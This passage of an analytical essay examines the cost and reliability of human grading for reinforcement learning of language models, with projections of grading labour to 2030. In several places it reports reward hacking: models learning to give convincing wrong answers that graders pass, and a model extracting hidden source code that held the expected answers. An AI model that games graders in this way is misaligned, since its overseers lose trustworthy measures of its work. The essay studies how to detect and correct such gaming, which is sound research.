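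They also fitted a curve to the results for the larger model. On this curve, going from 8 to 32 rollouts per prompt adds about 7 percentage points, whatever the error rates. Also on this curve, the model loses about 18 points compared with perfect grading if both error rates are 40%, but only 1.4 points if both are 30%. Recovering the 18 points would take about 36 times as many rollouts, if the trend continued that far.

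More rollouts sometimes made up for the errors. In an extra set of runs with equal error rates, the larger model did better with 64 rollouts and 30% errors than with four rollouts and no errors. That takes 16 times as many grades, so a developer would save money only if each quick grade cost less than a sixteenth as much as a careful one.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also report that false negatives hurt more than false positives, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Mitsuhashi and colleagues' models had easier problems and were right more often. But their curve gives this claim little support. It predicts that accuracy rises by nearly 8 points with a 30% false negative rate and no false positives, and by about 8.5 points with a 30% false positive rate and no false negatives. These apparent benefits may arise because the curve is a parabola, which can't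 stay level for moderate error rates and then fall steeply. They ran each combination of error rates only once and advise caution about the apparent benefit of false positives.

The same curve depends almost entirely on the sum of the two error rates, which also agrees with Rad and colleagues. J is 1 minus that sum, so a developer can learn a lot about a group of graders by having experts carefully regrade some of the group's work and estimating J from the results.

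The experiment doesn't refute the theory about where training ends. It used a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and in Rad and colleagues' equations, final accuracy does depend on J when there is such a penalty. Rad and colleagues used no penalty in their experiments. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also went through the problems only once, since the training reward had levelled off by then, and varied the rollouts per prompt instead of the length of training. Their results do suggest that under common settings, errors can lower accuracy by more than a developer can recover with four times as many grades.

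### Errors that a model can exploit

Both studies changed grades at random, so a model couldn't learn which wrong answers would pass. Human errors are often more consistent. If graders always accept a certain kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to give it.

Suppose 10% of a model's wrong answers contain a convincing but false calculation, and graders pass all of these, fail the other wrong answers, and fail 20% of right answers. The false positive rate is 10%, so J is 0.7, as in the earlier example. If the errors were random, all wrong answers would get an average reward of 0.1 and right answers 0.8. Here the convincing wrong answers get 1, more than the right ones. Training removes the other wrong answers first, so the convincing ones become a growing share of the wrong answers and J falls. Once all wrong answers are convincing, the false positive rate is 100% and J is −0.2.

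A developer can make up for random errors by collecting more grades, but more training makes consistent errors worse. To find out which kind is more common, the developer could have graders regrade some samples without seeing their first grades, and have an expert check the same samples thoroughly. If graders often contradict themselves, many of their errors are random, whereas errors are consistent if graders repeat a grade that the expert disagrees with.

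In a small example of the difference, Wang and colleagues trained the model on the sail problem with several answer keys. Replacing the original key, 12.8, with the more accurate 12.7 had little effect. When they changed the key to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, training consistently rewarded that mistake. The model's best MATH500 score was then 57.0%, below the 65.4% it reached with the same settings but no grades. When they changed the key to 929,725, an answer the model never gave, every rollout received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from the grades. Its best score was 64.4%, close to the result without grades.

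### A few very careful grades

If the main danger is errors that quick graders share, a developer may do better to buy a small number of very careful grades. Suppose 100 skilled employees each spend five working days on every label. In 50 working days they produce

$$100 \times \frac{50}{5} = 1{,}000\text{ labels}$$

This takes 40,000 hours and costs $4 million at $100 an hour, somewhat less than the cost given earlier for 100,000 half-hour grades. Someone with five days can run an agent's code, check its sources and reconstruct what it did to other people's files. They would probably use AI tools for some of this, so the grade might not be purely human.

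A thousand grades would cover only two steps of R1-Zero's training, so a developer would normally use them to improve a reward model. In one possible design, the developer trains the reward model on several hundred thousand quick labels, then trains a second predictor on the careful ones. For each rollout, the second predictor estimates how much higher or lower a careful label would be than a quick one, and the developer adds this difference to the reward model's score. If quick graders always overrate long reports, the second predictor could learn this from a fairly small number of examples. It couldn't learn to predict random slips, but those largely average out.

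Alternatively, a model trained extensively on short tasks might need only about a thousand good grades to adapt to long ones. If so, a developer with $2 million could spend $2,000 on each grade. This is a guess about how well models generalise, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

A thousand labels may be too few, since even Ye and Benton's lightest schedule for stories started with 3,000. Careful labels also go out of date, perhaps sooner with more capable models, which might find a reward model's weaknesses faster. But the reward model can grow with the model it grades, and a larger reward model may learn more from each label. The employees could also deliver their labels gradually during training, so that later labels covered recent rollouts and the run didn't have to wait 50 days.

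If a fault is rare, a random sample of a thousand rollouts might contain only one or two examples, too few to learn the correction from. The developer would instead have to give the careful graders rollouts that already looked suspicious.

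## Projecting the cost of human grading to 2030

A developer who can afford to have people grade a training run now may not be able to in 2030, because training runs will probably use far more computing power by then. How much the cost rises depends on how developers use that power. For the same computing power, longer rollouts give people fewer samples to grade, but each sample may take longer.

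### Three growth factors

The projection needs three yearly growth factors. Let c be the growth in compute for reinforcement learning, r the growth in compute per rollout, and t the growth in grading time per sample. A factor of 4 means that the quantity quadruples every year. Since the number of samples is total compute divided by compute per rollout,

$$\text{growth in samples} = \frac{c}{r} \qquad\qquad \text{growth in labour} = \frac{c \times t}{r}$$

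To get the labour after n years, multiply the starting hours by the labour growth factor n times.

If grading time grows as fast as compute per rollout, t and r cancel and labour grows by c, so moving to fewer, longer samples saves no labour.

The scenarios below start from R1-Zero's 5.3 million samples at five minutes each, or 444,000 hours of work, and assume that compute grows fourfold a year. R1-Zero dates from January 2025, so the three-year scenarios end in early 2028 and the five-year ones in early 2030. The last column shows the share of samples that $10 million would cover at $50 an hour, which is 45% at the start.

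| Scenario | r | t | Samples after 3 years | Time per grade after 3 years | Hours after 3 years | Hours after 5 years | Share covered by $10 million after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More rollouts | 1 | 1 | 341 million | 5 minutes | 28 million | 454 million | 0.7% |
| Longer rollouts, same grading time | 4 | 1 | 5.3 million | 5 minutes | 444,000 | 444,000 | 45% |
| Longer rollouts, slower grading | 4 | 2 | 5.3 million | 40 minutes | 3.6 million | 14 million | 5.6% |
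| Much longer rollouts, grading time to match | 8 | 8 | 670,000 | 43 hours | 28 million | 454 million | 0.7% |

In the bottom row, the number of samples halves every year while the total labour still quadruples. By early 2028, each grade takes more than a working week. Even if 8,192 people each graded one rollout per round, the run's 81 rounds would take about 3,500 hours of grading, or 87 working weeks. By 2030, a single grade would take 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work. Nobody could train a model that way, so well before then rollouts would have to lengthen more slowly or people would have to grade them less thoroughly.

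The largest runs today probably use more graded samples than R1-Zero, an open model from early 2025, by an unknown factor. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. A developer who spent equally on the two stages, as xAI reported for Grok 4, would have used 27 times as much reinforcement learning compute on the same base model, but nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of that increase went into extra rollouts. The unknown factor multiplies all the hours in the table but doesn't change the growth rates, so the growth rates are more trustworthy than the totals.

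### How fast compute may grow

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, extends the trend and expects the largest models of 2030 to need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, which is almost exactly fourfold growth a year.

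Part of the past growth in compute came from longer training runs, which can't keep lengthening at the same rate. Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, developers would reach that limit around 2027. If training time stopped growing, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. In a separate forecast, Epoch AI expects training time to grow by 10% to 20% a year through 2030, which would put c at 3.9 to 4.3.

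The supply of chips could slow growth further. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold so much of the total that their growth falls towards that of chip production. Electricity could limit growth to a similar rate. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the data centre campuses then under discussion for 2030 could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, so the electricity supply would allow growth of roughly two- to fourfold a year to 2030.

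These forecasts are for training as a whole, but if reinforcement learning already takes about half of the total, it can't grow faster than the total for long. With c between 2.5 and 5, the "more rollouts" scenario would need between 43 million and 1.4 billion hours of grading in 2030.

Models can also improve without faster growth in compute. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was sure that faster growth in compute wasn't the reason, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check these conclusions. If METR is right, models may become able to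 attempt longer tasks faster than compute grows, which would raise r and reduce the number of samples a given amount of compute can produce.

### Longer tasks and longer rollouts

The best-known evidence on task length is METR's 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, tests a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. A doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate, gives yearly growth by a factor of 3.3, and four months gives a factor of 8.

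*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) published METR's latest measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. METR had to add longer tasks to measure this, because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its previous set. The human times for the new tasks are partly estimates.

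Using this tenfold growth directly as r would be a mistake. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish a task several times faster than people, mainly because they take fewer steps. A task that takes people ten times as long may therefore need much less than ten times the compute. Erdil and colleagues used a trend of fivefold growth in rollout length a year, while the newer models in Epoch AI's comparison needed far fewer tokens for the same mathematics problems.

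The horizon has several weaknesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons may have come from crossing the range between two and 30 minutes. METR (2026) found that its horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. For example, the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

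METR's standard tasks are also self-contained, and programs can score them. METR notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

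An 80% success rate is higher than a developer would want in training, however, because a model learns fastest from tasks it solves about half the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For this kind of work, a developer would therefore train on tasks of about that length rather than tasks that take a working week. In March the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, a growth rate of more than 3.3-fold a year. Naam finds much slower growth at the 80% level.

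The compute per rollout could thus grow between twofold and eightfold a year. It would grow twofold if models keep finding shorter ways to do things, and eightfold if rollouts lengthen along with METR's time horizon.

### Whether longer tasks take longer to grade

Professionals in OpenAI's study of 44 occupations took 27% as long to grade a task as a professional would take to do it. That share may not hold for longer tasks, but if it does, work that takes a person a full week would take about 11 hours to grade.

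Leike argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, even in alignment research, which has no ground truth to check against. This is a good reason to think that grading takes less time than the task, but it doesn't show that grading time falls as a share of task time when tasks get longer, which is what t depends on. If the share stays at 27%, grading time grows in proportion to task length.

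Suppose instead that grading time grows with the square root of task length. If tasks and rollouts become eight times longer each year, t is then only 2.8, and labour grows by

$$\frac{4 \times 2.8}{8} = 1.4$$

a year instead of 4. After five years, the work would be about six times what it was at the start, not 1,024 times.

Which of these is more accurate probably depends on what people have to judge. Someone who grades only the finished product may not need much longer for a month's work than for a week's, because a report can take four times as long to research and still run to 20 pages. But someone who has to judge whether the agent did anything harmful along the way needs to look through the record of its actions, which grows with the rollout. Judging conduct is one of the main reasons to use human graders, so a developer who wants them to do it should assume that t is close to r.

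Dividing the work into parts doesn't avoid this. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) assume that people can give feedback only on outputs below a certain size, so the model has to learn a long task as a series of subgoals. They prove that the model can learn the whole task from feedback on the parts if people give numerical scores. If people can only say which of two outputs is better, they show that the model also needs higher-level feedback on how the parts fit together. Smaller parts limit the time each judgement takes, but a longer rollout has more parts, so a developer would save labour only by leaving some of them ungraded.

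### AI help for human graders

A grader who works with an AI assistant might need less time. Leike described two experiments at OpenAI. In the first, people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they were, and OpenAI trained a model on the results to point out faults. The model became better at finding bugs of this kind. In the second, people judged whether programs were correct without running them. Those who had the model's criticisms were more accurate on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

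The other experiment changed the answers people were checking. OpenAI trained one model to solve school maths problems correctly and another to produce convincing wrong solutions, while a small third model tried to tell them apart. As training went on, people checking the solutions became more accurate and took less time. Their accuracy fell when OpenAI instead used ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers. People had at most 45 seconds per solution, so they saved only seconds, and the problems were very easy. The model trained with the small checker also ended up well short of the mathematical ability it could have reached. Leike thought this might be because it had to do all its thinking in a form the small model could check.

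These results are from 2024. Current assistants are much better at finding bugs, but they may be less useful for the tasks that people most want humans to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR's staff also found none of the AI systems' designs for new evaluations useful. Epoch AI cautions that its evidence of faster AI progress comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

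Help also makes the grade less independent. Suppose an assistant notices 80% of faults, and a person who reads the whole rollout for 30 minutes notices 60%. If they miss different faults, together they catch

$$1 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 92\%$$

If the person checks only the passages that the assistant flagged and spends only five minutes, they need a sixth of the time and catch at most 80% of the faults. That is still better than the person alone. But nobody catches the faults that the assistant misses, and if the assistant resembles the developer's automatic grader, these may be the same faults that training rewards. A developer could measure the loss by having people grade a random subset of the samples without help and comparing the results.

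Leike also gives a reason not to count on models to make up for weak grading. OpenAI trained large models on labels from small ones, to simulate people supervising more capable systems. The large models did noticeably better than the small ones on ordinary language tasks, but hardly better as reward models.

Even a large one-time saving delays the rise in cost for only a limited time. When labour grows fourfold a year, halving the grading time delays reaching a given cost by six months, a sixfold saving delays it by about 16 months, and a tenfold saving, which a well-maintained reward model might bring, delays it by 20 months. Help changes the long-run result only if it keeps improving enough to hold t below r.

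### Auditing a sample

The same money can pay people to check a random sample of automatic grades, so the developer can estimate how often the automatic grader is wrong. The estimate's precision depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the run. If the true error rate is 10%, 10,000 checks will usually estimate it to within 0.6 percentage points, whether the run has five million samples or 341 million. At five minutes each and $50 an hour, those checks would cost $42,000.

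This makes the percentages in the scenario table a poor guide to what people can still find out. After three years, $10 million covers 0.7% of the samples in both the scenario with many short rollouts and the one with few very long rollouts. That is 2.4 million checks of short rollouts, or about 4,700 checks of long ones at 43 hours each. When people find no examples of a fault in n random checks, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3 in n samples, provided that they always recognise it. The $10 million could therefore rule out faults as rare as one in 800,000 short rollouts, but only one in about 1,600 long ones.

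The checks would also have to continue throughout the run, because the model changes. Spread over 81 rounds, 4,700 checks come to 58 per round, which gives a 44% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of that round's rollouts.

People can find more faults by looking at suspicious rollouts first. When METR tests a model, for example, AI models, keyword searches and staff scan about 1,000 rollouts for signs of cheating, and several people review the flagged ones before METR finalizes the scores. But a developer can't tell from flagged rollouts how common a fault is among the rest, so it also needs to check some rollouts at random.

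An audit is better suited to correcting the automatic grader than to punishing the model directly. Suppose a trick raises the reward by 1 and people check 0.7% of rollouts. They would have to subtract about 140 each time they caught the trick to stop it from raising the average reward. This wouldn't work with standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16, a single penalised rollout can't get a normalised score below −3.87, however large the penalty. A developer could use an algorithm without the division, but the model would then learn from rare, very large penalties, which could easily make training unstable.

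### Labour as a share of total spending

A larger bill for grading may be no harder to pay if spending on computing grows too. Let h be the growth in computing power per dollar and w the growth in graders' hourly pay. Labour costs grow by c × t × w / r and computing costs by c / h, so

$$\text{growth in the ratio of labour cost to computing cost} = \frac{h \times t \times w}{r}$$

The growth in compute, c, cancels out, so the ratio depends only on prices and on how grading time compares with compute per rollout.

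Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. It also reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, which implies that compute per dollar has grown at a similar rate, 1.43-fold a year. The next table uses the 1.49 figure, keeps graders' pay at $50 an hour, and starts from R1-Zero's computing cost of $202,000.

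| Scenario | Labour cost in early 2030 | Computing cost in early 2030 | Labour cost as a multiple of computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison (January 2025) | $22 million | $0.2 million | 110 |
| More rollouts | $23 billion | $28 million | 810 |
| Longer rollouts, same grading time | $22 million | $28 million | 0.8 |
| Longer rollouts, slower grading | $710 million | $28 million | 25 |

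In the "slower grading" scenario, the labour bill rises 32-fold, but computing costs rise faster, so the bill falls from 110 times the computing cost to 25 times. A developer who compared the two costs would say that human grading had become more affordable. If grading time doubled every year and compute per rollout tripled, the ratio would stay about the same while the labour bill rose roughly 140-fold.

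If grading time grows as fast as compute per rollout, the ratio of grading cost to compute cost rises by nearly half every year, even if graders' pay stays flat, because computing gets cheaper. Human grading would then take up a growing share of a training budget.

### Pay and the supply of graders

Doubling hourly pay only doubles the total cost, so pay matters much less than the growth factors. Pay may well rise, though. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. Experts who can get that much done with agents give up more work for each hour they spend grading, so they will probably want higher pay.

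Mercor paid its contractors roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026, which is one measure of the supply of graders. At that pace and $50 an hour, they would work about 16 million hours a year. The "more rollouts" scenario needs 1.7 times as many hours in early 2028, which a handful of companies could probably supply, since Mercor grew from almost nothing in about two years. In 2030 the scenario needs 28 times Mercor's hours, or 218,000 people working full time on one run. The money might still be available, since *AI in 2030* expects the largest models to need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, and a tenth of $200 billion would pay 96,000 people full time at $100 an hour.

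Small professions would run out of graders first. Higher pay would mostly draw graders away from other jobs, and people from larger professions who filled in would make more mistakes on specialist work.

### Which inputs matter most

The table below varies one input at a time, starting from the "slower grading" scenario, which needs 14 million hours in 2030. The ranges for c and r come from the evidence above, and the range for t runs from no growth to growth as fast as compute per rollout.

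| Input | Range | Hours of grading in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute (c) | 2.5 to 5 | 1.4 million to 43 million |
| Growth in compute per rollout (r) | 2 to 8 | 454 million to 444,000 |
| Growth in grading time (t) | 1 to 4 | 444,000 to 454 million |

Uncertainty about compute changes the answer by a factor of about 30, while uncertainty about either r or t changes it by a factor of about 1,000. The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of r and t, because longer rollouts tend to take longer to grade, so the two probably rise together. A projection of the cost of human grading based only on forecasts of training compute leaves out these two less certain inputs.

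Developers could help narrow the estimate of r without revealing much. For two successive models, they would need to publish the average number of tokens per rollout and either the number of rollouts or the share of compute that went into reinforcement learning. A company that wants to keep these figures secret could publish only the ratios between the two models.

Measuring t would require a fairly cheap experiment. Researchers could have experts grade agents' work on tasks of the same kind that take people one, four, 16 and 64 hours, and time how long the experts need to reach the same accuracy at each length, as judged by a much more thorough review. Two experts could grade each rollout, one with an AI assistant and one without. With 50 rollouts at each length and grading times of about 27% of the task time, the grading would take about 2,300 hours and cost $230,000 at $100 an hour. The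 thorough reviews would cost several times as much. Researchers would also have to plant some harmful actions in the records, because otherwise the experts could save time by ignoring the agents' conduct without losing accuracy.
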